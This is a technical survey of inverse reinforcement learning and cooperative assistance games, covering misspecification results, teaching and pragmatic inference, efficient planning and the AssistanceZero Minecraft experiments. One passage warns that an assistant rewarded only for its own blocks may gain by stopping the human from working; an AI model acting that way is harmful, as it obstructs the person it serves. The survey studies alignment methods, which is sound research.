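Any of these assumptions gives the machine a model of how people choose, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors are harmless when data is unlimited. If the machine assumes perfect rationality, no error is harmless. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it still infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact frequencies. A commuter who takes the worse road out of habit on most evenings breaks this condition.

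A stricter test is whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, including poor ones. Under this test, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of the rationality parameter β. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the machine only needs the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

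In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They showed that if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, there is no guarantee that the error in the inferred reward will be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

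This can happen through shaping bonuses. Suppose a machine assumes that the commuter's discount factor is 0.90 when it is really 0.91. The machine can add 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward that fits the data, and the new reward will fit equally well. For the real commuter, the bonus cancels out only if it has the form 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The machine's bonus differs from this by −0.01Φ(s′), so if Φ is 10,000 for the jam and 0 elsewhere, the machine has in effect added a penalty of 100 for every jam.

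A machine that favored small or simple rewards would probably not choose such a large Φ. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, but the true reward has to remain among them. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how large the error would usually be.

They also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to very large errors in the reward. With β = 1, a commuter who values the lane 0.01 more than the highway takes it on 50.25% of trips, and one with the opposite preference takes it on 49.75%. Even with 1,000 recorded trips, an observer could hardly tell them apart. Confusing them does little harm here, because neither commuter cares much which road they take. But the distance measure ignores strength of preference, so it treats them as complete opposites.

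### Biases that reveal a preference

Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the machine has the right model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers with four possible rewards, which put different weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. Among those who planned three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged. A machine that knew how far ahead the driver planned got about half of the information it needed to identify the reward from a three-step driver, but less than 1% from a seven-step driver.

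Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small random decision problems, where they tried several biases at different strengths. Given enough data, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than a rational person's would. They also proved that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it exactly.

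The benefit depends on having the right model. A machine that treats a biased person as merely noisy could end up with a worse estimate of their preferences than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, or more.

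In many cases, a machine that modeled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness was better than none. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but in the random problems the machine had only 64 candidate rewards to choose from, which limited how large its errors could be. All of the people were simulated, because the researchers could not check a real person's true reward.

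### Facts that the expert saw

Sometimes an apparent mistake is a good decision based on information missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records leave it out, standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time, even though the records are equally consistent with doctors who are always right.

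The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey attribute apparent mistakes to factors the economist can't see, but they treat those factors as a new random shock at each decision. This describes a patient's condition poorly, because the same condition may affect every decision during a hospital stay.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the experts' actions to look optimal. Their method fits one reward to all the recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would explain the remaining actions. Large adjustments suggest that the records may leave out a lot.

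In simulated navigation tasks, the size of the adjustments matched the amount of hidden information. It was 1.2 when the expert knew one hidden fact that determined a single turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts did. The researchers then used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With 14 clinical variables and the time, the fitted reward alone predicted 63% of the clinicians' treatments, and the average adjustment was 5.6. With only the time, it predicted 55%, and the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding variables that predicted little hardly changed the adjustments.

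With the adjustments, the method matched about 90% of treatments in both cases. This isn't independent evidence that the clinicians were right, because the method fits the adjustments to the same decisions it then explains. It also assumes the clinicians are experts, so it would attribute a careless doctor's errors to missing information too. It can't recover any information that is missing. Benac and colleagues suggest using the results to judge a dataset. If the adjustments are large, researchers may need to collect better data or treat conclusions from the existing data with more caution.

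## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game

In all the methods so far, the machine watches an expert act. The commuter takes whichever road seems best for getting home, without considering what an observer might learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL to address two problems they saw with this arrangement.

One complaint about inverse reinforcement learning is that the robot may adopt the human's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone's mornings can infer that the person wants coffee, and then try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP that such a robot might wash its own face and then try to drink the coffee, when a helpful one would make coffee while its owner was washing. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, which the robot gets better at as it learns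 what that reward is.

The other, harder problem is that IRL assumes people perform a task efficiently, which is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who wants a robot to take over making coffee should slow down, explain the steps, and show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what a button does or try making a cup under supervision. Standard IRL doesn't model these interactions because it assumes the human is only trying to get coffee.

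### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. Its definition lists:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
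- P₀(s, θ), the prior probability of each starting state and each θ
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, although both know P₀. In each round, both players see the current state and choose an action. They then see each other's action and receive the same reward, and the state changes according to T while θ stays fixed. Each player's policy can depend on everything that player has observed. The robot observes only states and actions, not rewards, so it can't infer θ from the rewards.

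The reward function has no separate term for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach whenever a better-informed robot will later gain more reward than is lost by teaching, and the robot has a reason to ask, watch or experiment whenever the later gain exceeds the reward lost by doing so.

### Two players reduced to one

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Finding the best pair is extremely hard in general games where cooperating players see different things, because each has to consider what the other has seen, what the other believes about them, and so on. Computer scientists call these problems decentralised POMDPs, and the running time of the general algorithms for them grows doubly exponentially.

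CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a technique from control theory in which an imagined coordinator sees only what both players can see. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says which action to take for each possible θ. The human takes the action the rule gives for the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from that action.

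The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this POMDP is equivalent to the original game. The robot has no private information, so it can simulate the coordinator and follow the instruction meant for the robot. The human can also simulate the coordinator, then apply the coordinator's rule to θ. Conversely, the coordinator can simulate any pair of policies the players might have used.

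In a POMDP, the best action depends only on the current belief about the hidden state. The coordinator and the robot see the same things, so they have the same belief about θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the state of the world, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that if two histories end in the same state with the same robot belief, the players can behave identically after both. The human can also keep track of the robot's belief because the human has seen everything the robot saw.

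The reduced problem may still be very hard. In each round, the coordinator chooses among |Aᴿ| × |Aᴴ|^|Θ| instructions, which comes to 177,147 if each player has three actions and θ has ten possible values. Later algorithms avoid listing them all. POMDPs are also hard to solve. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an assistant that helps a person with a hidden goal, where the person follows a fixed policy that the assistant already knows. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world itself is deterministic, and researchers believe such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Their proof uses a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they regard such cases as pathological.

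### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to examine apprenticeship learning. They split the game into a learning phase, when the human and the robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, when the robot acts alone. The robot learns nothing more about θ during deployment, so it can plan with the average θ under its belief.

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies, and each acts once. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

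Suppose the human ignores the robot and maximises the reward from their own two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*. The human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three choices are worth the same.

The robot's best response to this human is ordinary IRL. After seeing two staples, it knows that θ is below 0.5 and takes the average, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each only 50, so it makes staples. After two paperclips, it makes paperclips. After one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5, where 90 of one kind would be worth only 45, and makes 50 of each. The human's choice therefore decides the final total:

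| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more staples, for a total value of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the total value rises to 51.

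The human is indifferent when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the other threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should therefore make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert does so at only one value of θ. So demonstration by expert is not the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations.

When θ is 0.46 and the robot sees one of each, it now uses IRL to infer, wrongly, that θ is 0.5. This error does no harm because making 50 of each is still the right choice. If the robot realises what the human is doing, it will replace the single value 0.5 with a range centred on 0.5, but its choice won't change. Each player's policy is then a best response to the other's.

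In this example, the human's best response only slightly raises the total averaged over all values of θ, from 69.0 with expert demonstrations to 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28, so one well-chosen demonstration achieves nearly all of the gain possible from knowing θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that expert demonstrations are suboptimal in some games, so such demonstrations may still be the best choice in others. They still expect experienced users of apprenticeship systems to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that maximise reward, and they warn designers that these users will violate the software's assumption that demonstrations maximise reward. Hadfield-Menell offered anecdotal support for this when he told AXRP that he gives robots better information than a novice would because he knows what mistakes their inference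 tends to make. He also said he knows people who avoid clicking on things they would like to read because clicking would make the recommender system show them more of the same.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Working out the human's best response exactly is feasible for two staples and a paperclip, but not for most tasks. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. A robot that runs IRL tries to match the feature totals it saw in the demonstration. The human should therefore produce totals that point the robot to the true θ. Their rule picks the demonstration τ that maximises

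φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals in the demonstration, and φ_θ is the list the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose reward parameters were θ. The first term is the reward the human collects while demonstrating. The second term penalises demonstrations that would mislead the robot, and η sets the weight of this penalty.

An expert's demonstration often does badly on the second term. The robot in the experiment used maximum entropy IRL, which models people as following a spread of good routes. If a map has two areas of high reward, the robot expects the average totals to reflect both. An expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the best place is, whereas the rule sends the human to both areas.

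They tested this on a grid. Each feature measured closeness to a fixed point, and its weight could be anything from −1 to 1. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started again from a random position and had to navigate alone. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights for maps with 3 features and for maps with 10, and tried both kinds of demonstration with each set. They measured the robot's regret, the difference between the routes predicted by the true and inferred rewards (as a KL divergence), and the distance between the two rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell reports the averages, and lower is better in every column:

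| Demonstration | Features | Regret | Difference in routes | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| Instructive | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 10 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. With 3 features, they almost eliminated the regret. With 10, they cut it by nearly three quarters, although the inferred reward was hardly closer to the true one. Most of the improvement therefore came from more accurate estimates of the parts of the reward that affected the robot's route.

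A further experiment varied the rationality parameter β, which here describes how reliably the robot *expects* the human to choose well. At β = 0, the robot treats the demonstration as random and learns nothing. If β is very high, it expects only the single best route, and many different rewards have the same best route, so the human cannot show it which one is true. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of β, where the robot allows for some error and a good teacher can therefore convey more about the reward.

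In these tests, a program that knew the robot's algorithm and had η tuned in advance simulated the human. The results therefore show how much a person could gain by teaching well, but not whether real people would teach that way.

### Agreeing on what an action means

The optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is unrealistic, since it assumes that a designer can program the human as well as the robot. They left the problem of how two independent players adapt to each other for later work, but suggested that calculating the optimal pair might help to train people as teachers.

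In the office example, suppose the robot takes two paperclips as a request for staples and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who knows this and wants staples should make two paperclips, since the robot's 90 staples matter far more than the human's two items. Neither player can then do better by changing policy alone, yet the total averages 68.28, which is less than with plain expert demonstrations. The result is much worse if only the robot uses the reversed code. A human who cares only about staples then makes two of them, receives 90 paperclips and ends up with 2 staples instead of 92.

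Hadfield-Menell proved that two strategies can be best responses to each other and still do worse than the best pair, using an example in which the players could communicate without losing any reward but don't. Some people like lava and others dislike it just as much, but they agree about everything else. The training area contains no lava and has several equally good routes. If the human picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and later has to guess whether to enter an area that contains it. Neither player can fix this alone, because the choice of route conveys information only if both interpret it the same way. If they had agreed that one route meant "I like lava", the robot would always choose correctly.

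Codes can carry far more information than ordinary demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell gave the example on AXRP of a maze with three squares, in which a person could spell out arbitrarily complicated preferences in binary by moving left or right. But there are many possible codes, and if the robot uses the wrong one, there is no limit on how badly it may behave. It might even minimise the person's reward. Demonstrations are more robust because they rely only on people doing roughly what they want, and people's mistakes tend to be smaller when more is at stake. The human's best response in the original office example has some of this robustness because it works with a robot that runs ordinary IRL. The human has to understand the robot, but the two don't have to agree on a code.

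Players who meet repeatedly may be able to learn a shared code. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a one-round game that the same two players repeat many times. The human's preference can change from round to round, in a sequence fixed before play starts. The human sees the preference and acts, and the assistant responds to the action. Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant then sees the reward, which lets it learn by trial and error.

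Each player has its own learning algorithm. The human's algorithm works out a good plan for both players, carries out the human's half and rarely changes the plan, so that the assistant has time to adapt. Over many rounds, the average reward per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Cutting the bound on any shortfall from that level to a tenth takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or about 100 times as many if the players start with an agreed way of translating sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant.

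Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63%, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit applies even if one planner controls both players, so it comes from the difficulty of the computation, not from the lack of agreement. It is a worst-case limit, and many games may be easier. The bigger obstacle in practice may be that the guarantee holds only if the human also follows the prescribed algorithm.

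### How CIRL differs from its neighbours

Fern and colleagues had already put a hidden goal into a POMDP. In their *hidden-goal MDP*, an assistant sees the state of the world and everything a person does, but not the person's goal. One of their assistants watched people look for a folder on a computer and offered shortcuts to where they seemed to be going. The person doesn't have to be a good planner, but their policy is fixed and depends only on the current state and the goal. This makes the person part of the assistant's environment. With such a policy, the human in the office example would still make two staples at θ = 0.49 whatever the robot did with them, and the average total would stay at 69.0. CIRL lets the human respond to the robot, which gives the human an incentive to teach.

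Research on *optimal teaching* looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes had a teacher choose the starting positions for an expert's demonstrations to minimize the learner's uncertainty. In CIRL, by contrast, learning is useful only if it increases reward. The human with the staples sends the same message whether θ is 0.1 or 0.3, because the robot should make staples either way. The robot's abilities also limit what it needs to know. As Hadfield-Menell explained on the AXRP podcast, a robot that can only design computer chips doesn't need to know what its owner likes for breakfast.

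Economists study a similar relationship in *principal–agent* models, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has their own desires. The employer may reward one thing while hoping for another, a problem Steven Kerr described in a 1975 paper. In CIRL, the robot has no desires of its own, and all the misalignment comes from its ignorance of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that if people could write down the correct reward, they could program it into the robot. This assumes that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers give it.

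The comparison with *reward learning* matters most for the design of AI systems. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote a 2020 paper on the subject, explained it on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has two separate modules, one that works out what people want and one that acts on the answer. An assistance system combines the two, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot would probably guess wrong, but all three pies have the same crust. An assistance robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then add it. A system with separate modules can't form this plan because the module that bakes doesn't have asking Alice as an available action.

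Shah distinguishes what a system does from how its developers trained it. Developers might use human feedback to train either kind of system, so training with feedback doesn't by itself make a system an assistant in this sense.

### What the human is supposed to know

CIRL assumes that the human knows θ from the start. Lawrence Chan, who began working with Hadfield-Menell as an intern in 2017, calls this "very weird" in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. People often can't tell whether they will like durian or coriander until they try it. Chan and Hadfield-Menell went on to study a version in which the human discovers the reward by experience. This makes the robot's problem much harder, because the robot also can't observe what the human has learned so far. It needs a belief about the human's belief, and the reduction to a belief about θ no longer applies.

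The assumption that θ never changes is also awkward. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that θ could stand for a person's deepest interests, which may well be stable, but then the link between θ and behaviour could be extremely complicated, and the person might not know θ. Or θ could stand for what the person wants today, which they know and which affects what they do, but which will be different tomorrow.

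A third difficulty is the prior. Bayes' rule can correct a prior that gives the true reward too low a probability, but not one that gives it zero probability. Hadfield-Menell thinks the most likely cause of this failure is a missing feature. A social media company can measure how much time people spend on its site but may not be able to measure how much they regret it. If regret is missing from every reward in Θ, the system can become certain of a wrong value of θ.

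*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the more basic assumption that the human has a utility function. A robot in an assistance game makes this assumption even though it is uncertain which function the human has. If people's values don't take that form, learning more about θ won't reveal the problem. The objection applies equally to IRL, which also starts from a set of candidate rewards.

Assistance games have had little influence on how companies train their systems. Chan thinks this is because they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and he doesn't think they proved very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, the standard approach was to train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a neural network to score well on it, with no human acting alongside the machine. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical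 tool, and that building today's systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because current methods can't track uncertainty about objectives well enough.

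## Computing and training good assistants

Building a working assistant from the CIRL game is difficult for two reasons. First, the robot has to plan over beliefs, because an action's value depends partly on what the robot will learn from the human's response, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Second, the robot needs a model of how the human behaves, because the same action can be evidence for different goals depending on why people take it.

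### A smaller planning problem

The coordinator solves a CIRL game by choosing among a huge number of rules for the human, each listing an action for every possible θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can skip nearly all of them. The human knows θ, so once the coordinator has decided how the robot will respond to each action, it can work out which action the human will choose for each θ.

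Their method works backwards from the end of the game and builds conditional plans for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of an action to take now, aᴿ, and a further plan, σ[aᴴ], to follow after each action the human might take. In a cooking game, for example, the robot might prepare meat now, then add bread if the human prepares bread and tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes. The planner has already valued the later plans, so the value of σ in state s under parameters θ is

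V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V(σ[aᴴ], s′, θ)

where the maximum runs over the human's actions and the sum over the possible next states. The maximum finds the human's best action separately for each θ, so the planner never has to compare whole rules. In the earlier example with three actions each and ten values of θ, the planner considers only the robot's three actions in each round instead of 177,147 instructions. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that each backward step needs less time and memory by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

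The same change lets the planner drop the assumption that the human is perfect. Instead of taking the maximum over the human's actions, it can take an average weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one. Those probabilities can come from Boltzmann rationality or any other rule based on the actions' Q-values. Because the Q-values include the robot's later responses, even an error-prone human in this model has a reason to teach.

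In each round of the cooking game, the human and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and they score 1 if they end up with the recipe the human wanted. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, exact planning took 395 seconds with the standard update and 0.11 seconds with the new one. With four recipes, planning with the standard update ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. When a third ingredient was added, planning took five seconds with the new update and had not finished after two hours with the standard one.

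Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate planners and solved one game with about 10 billion states. But most of those states described the food on the counter, and there were very few things the human might want.

### Hints in the kitchen

A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets them with that in mind. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) illustrates this with a human who wants soup and a robot that believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A *literal* robot, which assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, doesn't learn enough from this to change its belief. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have used the turn to add spinach if she wanted salad, so she must want soup.

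The meaning of waiting is hard to work out because it depends on what a salad lover would do, which depends on how the robot would interpret waiting. Fisac and colleagues solved for the human's choices and the robot's interpretation together, assuming a Boltzmann-rational human. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time, against 46% when the human acted as a lone expert and the robot used standard IRL. With a very noisy human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, because hints help little when most of the human's actions are accidents.

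These comparisons change the human and the robot at the same time. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right recipe when the robot expected either a perfect teacher or a perfect lone expert.

| Simulated human | Robot expecting a teacher | Robot expecting a lone expert |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% |
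| Teaches, some errors | 96% | 97% |
| Acts alone, no errors | 74% | 70% |
| Acts alone, some errors | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the human's teaching. The robot's expectations about the human made little difference here, although a robot that expected a *noisy* expert acting alone succeeded only 75% of the time with a good teacher.

The same researchers ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with a virtual robot of each kind. They told the participants which robot was designed to expect teaching. The pragmatic robot did clearly better only when there were five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without prompting, at least in a two-round game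 with participants who mostly had technical backgrounds.

### One round of best responses

Solving for actions and interpretations together is expensive, even with the faster update. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which a short ladder of responses gives the optimal answer:

1. A lone expert pursues the goal and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot assumes it is watching that expert.
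3. A pedagogic human chooses actions by anticipating the literal robot's response.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes it is working with that pedagogic human.

In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. They have already stacked two, and each places one more, with the human going first. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

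A lone expert who wants the squat shape always places a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If the literal robot starts with probability b that the human wants the squat shape, then after seeing a block at the side it believes this with probability

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put a block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and finished it with a block at the side. For any b below one third, she cannot get the squat shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because both placements are perfectly rational for someone who wants the tall shape.

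The pedagogic human breaks this tie. Suppose she expects the literal robot to choose noisily, with a rationality parameter of 1. If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top is worth 1.76 to her, because the robot will then know her goal and usually respond correctly. Placing it at the side is worth 1.20. If she wants the squat shape, the side is worth 0.80 and the top −0.24. The best action now depends on her goal, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can conclude that she wants the squat shape, and adds the second side block.

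How confident the robot can be in this conclusion depends on how reliable it expects her to be. Starting from b = 0.25, a pragmatic robot that assumes β = 1 raises the probability of the squat shape only to 0.40 and still builds the tall one. At β = 5, the probability rises to 0.86. The argument also works only if she expects the literal robot to make some errors. If she thought it never erred and b were below one third, both placements would certainly lead to the tall shape, so someone who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to prefer either placement.

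Lazarski and Fisac call a game *action-separable* if every goal has pedagogic actions that are best for no other goal, and if taking those actions earns the pair as much reward as they could earn if the robot already knew the goal. They proved that the fourth rung of the ladder is already optimal in such games. Their algorithm checks both conditions and finds the solution in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of possible pairs of actions.

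These conditions exclude any game with more goals than human actions, since each goal needs its own action. The earlier game with paperclips and staples fails to meet them for this reason, and also because someone who slightly prefers staples has to give up a little reward to signal that the robot should make some of each. Lazarski and Fisac leave to later work the games where the robot needs several hints to identify the goal.

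### People who do not teach

A pragmatic robot may misread someone who isn't trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as a lone expert or a lone expert as a teacher. The table shows the answer for the block game, giving the average score when one person in four wants the squat shape and nobody makes random errors.

| Human | Robot | Average score |
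|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.5 |
| Lone expert | Literal | 1.5 |
| Lone expert | Pragmatic | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds in every game where both players share the same reward, although neighbouring pairs may tie. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a lone expert would. The literal robot is the best response to the lone expert, so the pair of lone expert and pragmatic robot ranks last. A robot that mistakes a lone expert for a teacher therefore never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a lone expert.

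They then tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people recruited online. Each person crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or carry a penalty. Half the participants earned points only for their own route, while the others also earned what a learner would score after watching them. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, it identified the safe colours slightly less often than the literal robot, though the difference was within the margin of error.

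Part of the reason is that people differ, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This didn't explain the whole result, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

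Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's actions better made no difference. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that such a model can make inference worse. Suppose three people give the same ambiguous signal, and two of them want B and one wants A. A model that gets the overall frequency of every signal right might treat this signal as equally likely under either goal. A cruder model that exaggerates how often people who want B use the signal could give the robot the correct two-to-one odds it needs.

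Lazarski and Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game, a lone expert who wants the squat shape always gets it from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. The pragmatic robot does worse for people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. The literal robot has the better average in this example because it serves the majority and ignores everyone else. A designer might reasonably prefer the robot that more people can steer.

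Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of expecting more from the teachers. The robot can also act in ways that reveal more about what the human wants. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner commits to a policy before the human responds. In a maze where the learner controls the doors, it sets the layout by choosing which to unlock. The human simply heads for the target, and the learner can rule out different target locations by watching the human's route through different layouts. This is the same idea as watching an expert in several environments, except that the learner creates the environments while also trying to help. The approach works well when the learner's policy has a large effect on what the human can do.

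### A house the assistant cannot see

All of these games have few enough goals to list. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the human can see the plan. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each player has over 20,000 actions to choose from, although most are impossible at any given moment.

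Placing or breaking a block scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away. The houses came from an existing collection of houses people had built in Minecraft, and some were kept for testing. Real houses have regular structures, so an assistant can infer a good deal from a partly built wall. It can also do some useful work, such as digging foundations, before it knows much about the plan.

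Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions followed by higher reward, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing. An untrained assistant places most of its blocks wrongly, so early on it mostly learns that building loses points. It is also hard to tell which actions helped, because the reward depends partly on what the human does and a sensible guess about the plan will sometimes be wrong.

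Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for placing correct ones, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the human from working.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result and the reward of each move. In an assistance game, the result depends on what the human does next, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or "heads":

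- the probability of choosing each assistant action
- the total reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next

The search simulates what might follow from the current situation. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, then draws a human action from the network's predictions. To score the assistant's action, it averages over the possible houses. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold a wooden block, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the same action is worth −0.2, so it is better to wait. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses the total to update the estimated value of every action along the way. After many simulations, the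 assistant favours the actions the search has tried most often.

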